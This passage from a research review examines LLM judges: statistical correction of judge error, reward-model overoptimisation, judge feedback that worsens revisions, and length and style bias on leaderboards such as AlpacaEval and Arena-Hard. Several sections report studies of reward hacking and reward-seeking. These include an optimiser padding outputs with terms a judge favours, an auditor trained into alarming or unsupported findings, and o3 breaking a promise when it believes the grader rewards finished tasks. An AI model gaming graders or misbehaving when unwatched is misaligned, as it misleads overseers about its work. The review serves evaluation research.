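The correction with shared rates made the wrong result far worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero. Separate rates produced intervals more than 90 points wide. Prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model, found the right winner but exaggerated the lead. Checking whether the judge's accuracy differs between the models would have given a warning in biology. On the mathematics questions, where the models were nearly tied, the same check found no clear difference, but shared rates still produced a false lead of 6 to 9 points for Qwen.

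Too few labels can also give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of *q* rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* addresses such instability by restricting *p* and *q* to a range that the labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% with separate ranges for different levels of the judge's confidence.

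### A taste that verdicts cannot reveal

Some developers try to correct a judge without any labels. They record a feature of each answer, such as its length, and have a statistical model estimate from the judge's pairwise verdicts how much the judge likes that feature. Xu and colleagues show why this can't work. Let *x* be 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, and let *c* be the judge's taste for elaboration. In the Bradley–Terry model, leaving out position, the judge's choice between answers A and B depends only on

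*s*_A − *s*_B + *c*(*x*_A − *x*_B).

Now add any number *d* to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract *d* from the taste:

(*s*_A + *dx*_A) − (*s*_B + *dx*_B) + (*c* − *d*)(*x*_A − *x*_B) = *s*_A − *s*_B + *c*(*x*_A − *x*_B).

A judge that strongly prefers elaborate answers can be just as likely to give each verdict as a judge with no such preference grading elaborate answers that really are better, so we can't tell the two apart from the verdicts alone. Position bias doesn't have this problem, because the same answer can appear first in one comparison and second in another, while its length stays the same.

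More comparisons don't help. When Xu and colleagues increased the number 26-fold, every value of *c* they tried fitted the verdicts equally well in all 48 sets of answers.

The software still prints an estimate, but the estimate comes from the statistical model's assumption that quality and the feature are unrelated. Xu and colleagues made this assumption true in their controlled tests, where correction raised the share of the best answers that five biased judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and the same correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

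One remedy is a set of trusted anchors, which are comparisons with known right verdicts. The developer applies the correction only if the corrected ranking matches the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more anchors, this rule never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, although the trials used only 60 sets of answers and can't rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. The rule also rejected many useful corrections, approving only 34% of them with 10 anchors and 59% with 40. Xu and colleagues allow a strong judge to supply the anchors, but if that judge shares the weaker one's biases, the rule would approve the wrong ranking.

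The other remedy is to show the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate form. Both versions have the same quality, so quality cancels out and, once the order effect is removed, the comparison depends only on *c*. For example, if the judge prefers the elaborate version 73% of the time, *c* is about 1. Verdicts on these pairs can therefore be used to estimate *c*, and more pairs make the estimate more precise.

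This needs no labels, but someone other than the judge still has to decide that the two versions are equally good. It also works only for features that the experimenter has thought of and can change without altering the content. Prediction-powered inference corrects for every bias at once, but it can't identify which one caused the error.

### The cost of knowing the error

A reference evaluator's errors must be measurable independently of the evaluator. These methods can measure them, but in the worked case this takes almost as many labels as evaluating the model without the judge. Measuring the judge's 2-point error to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,340 labels, compared with about 1,540 to measure the model's true rate directly to the same precision.

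If we knew *p* and *q* exactly, the judge's verdicts on 10,000 answers would give a standard error of 0.7 points, as good as about 3,400 labels. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, call the difference between knowing and estimating these rates the "oracle gap". They tested whether a model's failure rate was below a safety threshold, using 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts in one set of simulations. Every practical method, including several forms of prediction-powered inference, was less likely to certify a safe model than a test given the judge's exact error rates.

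How the developer collects the labels matters as much as how many there are. Arawjo advises drawing them at random from the answers being graded and never using those labels to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. A judge that agrees with people on all 30 labelled answers could still be wrong about 10% of the time, but the usual correction would treat it as perfect.

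The labels may be wrong too. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes and passes 80% of a model's answers, but the annotators wrongly fail one good answer in 20. Their labels put the pass rate at 76%, and the correction lowers the judge's accurate score to match. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to allow for this when the annotators' error rates are known and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. If both overrate confident prose, their mistakes are related, and they can agree on every answer, including those both get wrong. The judge's measured error will then be zero.

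## What happens when a model is optimised against a judge

A judge's measured error rate applies to answers like those it was measured on, and optimising a model against the judge changes the answers. Suppose a judge grades 99% of a model's ordinary answers correctly, and the other 1% are bad answers of one kind, which it gives its highest score. If a developer samples one answer per question, the judge will be wrong on about one question in 100. If the developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be an overrated one on 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%, of questions. With 100 samples, the figure is 63%. Retesting the judge on ordinary answers would still show 99% accuracy.

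In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts the model after each batch of answers so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A kind of answer that was too rare to appear among a few hundred answers with trusted labels can then become the model's usual one.

### A gold model and its imitators

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

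They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. Their curves use *d*, the square root of this divergence. For best-of-*n* selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers, the divergence is

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835, so *d* is about 1.35. *d* grows slowly, reaching only 2.43 for 1,000 answers.

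Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

The starting model scores zero. Roughly, *a* describes how much optimisation helps at first and *b* describes how quickly it stops helping. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

The slope of the first curve is *a* − 2*bd*, so the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where it equals *a*²/(4*b*). At twice that distance, the gain is zero. The second curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), where the score equals *bd*.

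The table applies the best-of-*n* formula to two invented proxies. Both have *a* = 1, but *b* is 0.2 for the better one and 0.4 for the worse one.

| Answers sampled | *d* | Gold score, better proxy | Gold score, worse proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With four answers, the two proxies look similar. The worse one peaks at about 12 answers and the better one at about 1,400.

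Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so their gold scores peaked higher and later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. When the model being optimised had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it gained less because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

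Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy having to score answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data.

The gold model is the reference in this experiment only because the researchers chose it. OpenAI had trained it to predict human preferences, so it was itself a proxy. The curves show a small model's scores diverging from those of the larger model that labelled its training data, but not when people would have stopped preferring the answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models' scores may be correlated. If the proxy and gold models overrate the same answers, the gold score rises with the proxy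 score, so quality as judged by people could peak earlier than the curves suggest.

### How far the labels can take a model

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. They prove that the average gain from optimisation can be no more than

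*σ* √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. The second term arises because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers. The best of *m* independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about *σ*√(2 ln *m*) above the average, so even perfect use of the comparisons could not gain much more than that.

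To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding new prompts. For each proxy, they then sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 unseen prompts and found the number of samples at which the gold score peaked.

The peak score rose in line with √(ln *M*). For the smallest proxy, this formula had an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, but ln *M* had an R² of 0.990, and the difference was not statistically significant. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, the square root fit significantly better. Under either formula, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the labelling by 500 but raises √(ln *M*) by only 40%.

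The practical advice is to let the divergence grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is roughly ln *n* − 1, so a developer who doubles the comparisons can at most double the number of answers sampled. Developers can use this rule to set the limit before optimising, whereas Gao's curves describe the peak for a particular proxy.

The same pattern held when the researchers added random noise that changed a third of the labels. Random noise is easier to handle than systematic bias because it averages out. If the model that supplies the labels is biased towards headings and bold type, the proxy learns that bias more accurately as labels are added. The experiment could not reveal this problem because its gold model is again correct by definition. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences, and with actual training of the language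 model, to future work.

### Acting on a judge's complaints

Prompted judges, which are not trained as reward models, can also steer a model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had models revise their answers after reading a judge's list of faults, then checked the results with an independent program or an answer key. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that a program can verify, such as a required length or keyword. On this test, the "blind" judge saw only the answer, while the "informed" judge also saw the instructions.

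| Share correct | Instructions followed | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After a blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After an informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After a bare request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a report from the checker itself | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Asking a model to revise can change its answers even if the feedback is worthless, so a request to revise without feedback is an important control. On IFEval, models given only that request fixed 98 failed instructions and broke 56 that they had followed. With the blind judge's report, they fixed 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the models broke the other 146 while editing something else.

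On a subset of 300 answers, the share of instructions followed fell from 85% to 73% after one round with the blind judge, then to 71% and 68% after two more, even though the judge examined each new version afresh. In an ordinary evaluation, the judge's false complaints would have made the score too low. Here, the models acted on those complaints and made correct answers wrong.

Because a judge that sees none of the instructions may seem an unfair test, Kumar and colleagues also tried a more realistic one, in which the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as if a developer had put those in a separate system prompt. The share of instructions followed still fell by 8 points. On the factual questions, the blind judge saw the question but not the source text, as is the case for many judges in use. The drop there was 4 points, but simply asking for a revision caused a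 drop of 3, so most of it may have come from revision itself.

Giving the judge full information did not guarantee an improvement. With the Gemini model in the table as the informed judge, the IFEval score was barely higher than with the bare request, and the arithmetic score was slightly lower than before. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the informed judge, scores on all three tests rose, by 7, 16 and 6 points.

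### Scores that rise without the work improving

An optimiser can discover a judge's preferences through repeated selection, without being told what they are. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt to raise the second model's score from a judge. In one case, an agent found and explained problems in contracts, and the judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser added a standard opening full of terms that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding problems.

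This is a field report based on single runs and small test sets. Each suite that scores explanations has fewer than 20 cases, and no single number of cases under 20 can produce both percentages. The before and after figures therefore probably come from different sets of cases, so the exact size of the jump means little. The separate measure of precision did not change, and that result is more informative.

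A judge's preferences can influence the result more under reinforcement learning. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew what a good investigation should find.

The first reward scored each investigation on how concerning its findings were, and the auditor learned to produce alarming findings. A second reward, which only marked each investigation as a success or failure, led it to state conclusions it had not established.

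The third attempt worked much better. The judge compared two investigations of the same target, and half of each training batch used harmless targets. These were needed to keep false alarms low, because without them an auditor that always reported something suspicious would never have been wrong. The final auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms, and also did well on a separate set of models whose hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. A model judge can therefore supply a useful reward, at least when the training includes cases that penalise the auditor's most obvious mistake.

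When a model's reward depends on nothing outside the model, training can push its behaviour in almost any direction. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model rated its own answers from 0 to 9 and was trained with those ratings as its reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced very different models. One claimed to have feelings, another wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, and a third declared in its answers that they deserved full marks. The prompts mostly concerned the model itself and had no clear right answers, so the runs might have diverged less on a task with firm criteria.

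### Models that learn what the grader wants

In all of these cases, the optimiser could have found whatever scored well by chance. A capable model might also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A model is reward-seeking without reward-hacking if, for example, it could cheat on a software test but doesn't because it expects the grader to notice. Such a model might cheat if it thought nobody was checking.

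Ordinary tests can't detect this, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes:

1. Write thousands of realistic documents, such as memos and news articles, which state that the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite.
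2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each does the first thing.

If the grader's supposed preference determines the model's behaviour, the two copies will behave differently. Naming a second authority matters because a model told only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it.

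Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish its coding task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks.

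| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finished tasks roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. The late model had broken its promise at nearly the same rate, close to 87%, before it read any of the documents. It already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted, and it became honest when it learned that honesty would earn the reward. The effect grew similarly between the two stages in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

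Højmark and colleagues also tested models' preferences on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader's style grew during training, whether the rival authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law, but the growth was clear on only some of the tests. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less, so the later models were not simply becoming more responsive to whatever they had read. The method also had trouble with one model deliberately trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests.

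The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong user vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, and neither study can show which difference matters. The documents given to o3 described an automated grader of code, so the experiment also did not test whether a model trained on a language model's verdicts would become equally attentive to that judge, though that is a reasonable guess.

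### Why such habits spread

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to predict which traits spread during training. In the equation's simplest form, the change in the share of answers with a trait equals the covariance between the trait and the reward, divided by the average reward.

Suppose half of a model's answers contain a bulleted list. The judge passes 60% of the answers with a list and 40% of the others, and training copies each answer in proportion to its reward. The covariance between having a list and reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share of answers with lists rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10, from 50% to 60%. After another round, it is 69%.

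Optimising against a judge can make lists more common even if the judge has no direct preference for them. In the paper's toy experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an answer, but a trait that tended to accompany quality still became more common. Traits that tended to accompany poor answers declined, and a trait that no answer had at the start could not spread. Testing a judge for direct preferences would therefore miss some of the traits that training on its scores will encourage.

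*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a formal framework for measuring these pressures, so that researchers can test competing explanations of why a trait spreads.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. A plausible reason is that a trick for one kind of task is reinforced less as the tasks become more varied, whereas working out what the grader rewards is reinforced on nearly all of them.

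Developers often try to correct a model's bad habit by adding training tasks on which that habit fails. But a model that has learned to predict the grader correctly also does well on the new tasks, so they don't train it to stop.

### Larger, combined, refreshed and restrained judges

A larger judge helps when the smaller one's errors come from a lack of capacity or skill. In Gao's experiments, larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. But a stronger judge can't make up for missing information. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on finding unsupported claims. Without the source text, their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 (guessing gives 0.5). With it, all three scored between 0.775 and 0.795, so giving the cheapest judge the source improved accuracy far more than switching to the most expensive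 judge.

Combining judges has produced smaller gains. Aouad and colleagues cite *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023). According to its subtitle, groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. As with panels that grade fixed answers, the benefit depends on the members making different mistakes. Kumar and colleagues acted only on faults that an informed judge reported in two different formats. After three rounds, the models followed 89.3% of instructions, compared with 89.9% when they were simply asked to revise. The same model probably wrote both reports, so their agreement was weak evidence that a fault was real.

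Updating the judge addresses the problem more directly, because the new proxy is trained on answers that the old one overrated. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit for reinforcement learning. If a developer divides a run of length *d* into *k* equal stages and trains a new proxy before each, the final gold score rises by *b* × *d* × ln *k*. At the distance where the gold score would peak with a single proxy, four stages would multiply the gain in that score by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4.

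They did not test this calculation. It assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same at every stage, and it must fail when the stages become very short. It also assumes a supply of fresh gold labels, which in practice would have to come from people or tests. If they come from the judge the model was optimised against, the new proxy will learn that judge's mistakes.

Early stopping doesn't require a new judge. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on divergence, which developers often add to reinforcement learning, acted much like early stopping in their tests. It ended optimisation sooner but gave no better gold score at a given distance. On the best-of-*n* curve, stopping at 80% of the best distance loses only 4% of the peak gain, and stopping at half loses 25%. For the better proxy in the table of invented examples, 80% of the distance means sampling about 150 answers instead of 1,400. Acting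 on fewer of a judge's complaints has a similar effect. When Kumar's models addressed only the blind judge's most serious complaint, the loss shrank from 10 points to 4.

A developer still has to know roughly where the peak is, and can't tell from the judge's scores. Wahi recommends keeping some cases out of the optimisation. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which suggests that the prompt was not fitted only to the training cases. But a model judge graded both sets, and an opening paragraph that raises the judge's scores on training cases would raise them on held-out cases too, so the held-out cases also need trusted labels.

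Wahi also lets simple mechanical checks overrule the judge. One check rejects any prompt whose output no longer has the required format. An earlier version had no such check, and its optimiser once replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The software then recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. These defaults happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real verdicts had been, so the system adopted the broken prompt. Such checks are hard for an optimiser to get around, but they cover only what somebody can write as a rule.

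Penalising bad behaviour that a judge detects can teach a model to misbehave in ways that the judge misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) proposes letting the model learn from the cheating that a monitor catches, but storing what it learns in a separate set of parameters. Deleting those parameters after training can also remove forms of cheating that the monitor never caught, presumably because related behaviours are stored together. The paper tests this only with small models and simple monitors.

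## Leaderboards and evaluation systems in use

Developers can see which models score well on a public leaderboard and adjust their own until the judge prefers them, which can have an effect similar to training a model on the judge's scores. On AlpacaEval, a well-known leaderboard graded by a language model, developers could gain many points just by making answers longer.

### Win rates on AlpacaEval

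AlpacaEval gives every model the same 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people asked an early chatbot. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

AlpacaEval randomizes the order of the two answers, but its original version did not correct for length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that AlpacaEval's developers had found a similar preference for longer answers in people. Once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, the judge's preference could be exploited further than human raters would probably have allowed.

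To measure the effect, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. These are some of the win rates, in per cent, before and after a correction for length:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Usual: raw | Usual: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
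| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

With its usual answers, Claude 2.1 was level with GPT-4. One added sentence asking for detail put it almost 9 points ahead.

### Predicting the verdict at equal length

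The corrected figures estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression in which the probability of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*M* + *L* + *I*))).

*M* is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and *I* adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. *L* is the effect of length:

*L* = *φ* × tanh(Δ/*σ*).

Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *σ* is its standard deviation, and *φ* is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The researchers get the corrected win rate by setting *L* to zero and averaging the probabilities again.

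Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline and *φ* is 1. It wins 50% of the time when the two answers are equally long, 68% when its answer is one standard deviation longer, and 72% when its answer is two standard deviations longer.

The correction raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, by 20 places. It lowered an open model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, by 8. Across the 38 models that also appeared on Chatbot Arena, the rank correlation with human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for that increase was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

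Asking for longer or shorter answers still changed the corrected win rates. The gap between the concise and detailed versions shrank from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 14 to 12 for GPT-4, and it grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Corrected win rates are higher overall, which makes the same relative change look larger in points. Some of the remaining gap may also reflect a real difference in quality, because a very short answer can leave out something the user needed.

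The correction assumes that differences in length should not count. If a model writes at length about subjects it understands and briefly about the rest, a good judge will prefer its long answers. The regression may attribute that preference to length and remove it. Xu and colleagues proved that verdicts alone can't distinguish a bias towards length from a justified preference.

Dubois and colleagues show how somebody could exploit the length correction. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. A penalty on large values of *φ*, added to prevent this, lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

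A length correction also has to suit the judge and the task. Soumik found that some judges prefer longer answers and others shorter ones, so a *φ* fitted to one judge's verdicts may be wrong for another. Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026) describes a commercial benchmark on which the preferred length varies by task. On one document-analysis task, the answers its judges picked averaged 6,422 tokens and the rejected answers averaged 3,405. On language detection, the picked answers averaged 58 tokens and the rejected ones 268.

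Fronset treats this preference as a bias, but some of it was probably justified, because naming a language doesn't require 268 tokens. AlpacaEval fits one *φ* per model for all instructions. If the judge favours longer answers on half of the instructions and shorter ones on the rest, *φ* could be close to zero and the correction would do almost nothing.

### What a correlation of 0.98 can hide

The rank correlation used here, Spearman's, is

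1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Imagine that a leaderboard of 38 models puts the bottom 30 in the right order and the top eight in exactly the reverse order. The differences for the top eight are 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 7, so Σ*d*² is 168. The correlation is 1 − 1,008/54,834, or 0.98.

AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out errors concentrated among the top models, though its real errors are probably spread more evenly. Most pairs in a long list are easy to order because one model is far better, and these pairs keep the correlation high even if the judge misorders the top few. Someone choosing between the best three models needs to know how often the judge orders those three correctly.

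### Arena-Hard

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard to distinguish models more clearly. They grouped 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo score each prompt on seven qualities, such as complexity, and chose 500 prompts from the topics that scored well. A judge then compares each model's answers with GPT-4's, seeing each pair of answers in both orders.

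Li and colleagues also used models to check the scoring of the prompts. They took the majority opinion of three other models as the "ground truth" for 200 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with it 85.6% of the time. They used human votes only at the end, as the standard for the final ranking.

Two further measures help where rank correlation fails. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. It was 87.4% for Arena-Hard but only 22.6% for MT-Bench, although MT-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.90 with human votes. Confidence agreement gives a pair +1 if the benchmark and the voters both clearly separate the two models in the same order, −1 if they clearly separate them in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise. The average over all pairs could not exceed separability. The published figures are higher, at 90.9% for Arena-Hard and 26.6% for MT-Bench, probably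 because Li and colleagues averaged only over pairs that the voters had separated.

The top five models on Arena-Hard's 2024 leaderboard had win rates between 77.6% and 79.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points, so their scores were too close to rank them.

Li and colleagues also kept the prompts and answers the same and changed only the judge. They compared the resulting rankings of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's:

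| Judge | Rank correlation with votes | Confidence agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 90.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.95 | 84.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.77 | 66.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 65.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini together | 0.97 | 91.5% |

If Claude 3 Opus had been the judge, the leaderboard would have looked quite different, and readers could not have told from the judge's verdicts alone that voters disagreed with them.

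The combined judge was meant partly to reduce self-preference. Compared with human votes, GPT-4 Turbo ranked five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places too high and four Claude models an average of one place too low. (The paper gives 0.8 for Claude, apparently because it divides the total for four models by five.) The combined judge ranked the OpenAI models an average of 0.4 places too low and the Claude models half a place too high. It was more balanced between the companies but no more accurate for these nine models. Its individual errors add up to 8 places, compared with 7 for GPT-4 Turbo, mainly because it ranked Claude 2.1 three places too high.

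### Controlling for style

Arena-Hard's style control extends AlpacaEval's length control to also cover headings, bold type and lists. Li and colleagues tested it by giving models different instructions about style. The table shows the scores for two of the models.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B, raw | Llama, controlled | Gemini 1.5 Flash, raw | Gemini, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
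| As much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
| As much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 |

Asking Llama for detail raised its raw score by 9 points but lowered its controlled score by 2. Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't game the controlled scores by changing length or markdown. None of these instructions raised a controlled score, but style still affected them. Telling Gemini to avoid markdown lowered its score by 17 points before the control and 13 after. Its answers also became about a fifth shorter, so it may have left out useful content.

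Arena-Hard's rank correlation with style-controlled human votes rose from 0.949 to 0.986 when the researchers also applied style control to Arena-Hard. If detail or clear formatting makes answers more useful, both style-controlled rankings leave out that benefit, and their agreement can't reveal the mistake.

### How public bodies and companies check their graders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a statistical framework for checking a judge during an ordinary evaluation. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score as the sum of several effects on a hidden scale, which cut-off points convert into marks from 1 to 10:

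hidden score = average + grader + model + (grader × model) + item + (grader × item).

The grader effect is a judge's general severity, which distorts results little when the same judge compares two models. The grader × model effect can distort the comparison more, because it includes any favouritism towards one of them. The framework estimates each effect with an uncertainty range.

Agreement between people and judges can be low mostly because some graders are stricter than others, which a developer could correct for. In one simulated example, agreement was worse than chance but rose substantially when the researchers removed each grader's average severity. All the examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't show how biased real judges are.

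*Skewed Score* also suggests a way to decide whether a judge is close enough to a human grader. A common rule treats a grader effect between −0.18 and 0.18 as negligible. The effect is half the difference between the two graders, so they could count as equivalent even if one passed 54% of answers and the other 46%. That range is too wide for a developer looking for a 2-point gain between two versions of a model, if the judge is stricter with one version than the other.

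The final check in this framework compares the judge's scores with a human expert's, which the framework treats as a form of ground truth. If the expert is too generous, an accurate judge will appear too harsh.

Google published its own guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports three recommendations:

1. Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary.
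2. Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure corrected for chance.
3. Use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by having at least two different models grade the same output.

Only the second compares the judge with something other than a model. Qwen 3 8B would pass the first despite its strong position bias. Even a good kappa on the second would not show which model the judge's errors favour.

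According to Lagonsin, Google also says that consensus between judges can help teams notice a decline in quality without immediate human review. But consensus won't reveal problems that all the judges miss. In the Amazon article *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Accurate judges also agree often, though, so a team would need trusted labels to tell shared accuracy from shared error.

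Some developers check their judges against failures they created. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted failures into records of AI coding sessions and had judges score the severity of 2,904 records. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score more harshly than Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. If a score above some threshold triggers an alert, replacing one judge with another would change the number of alerts even when the coding agents behave the same. The researchers know which failures they inserted, so they can reliably check the judges on those, but the check may not cover failures that occur naturally.

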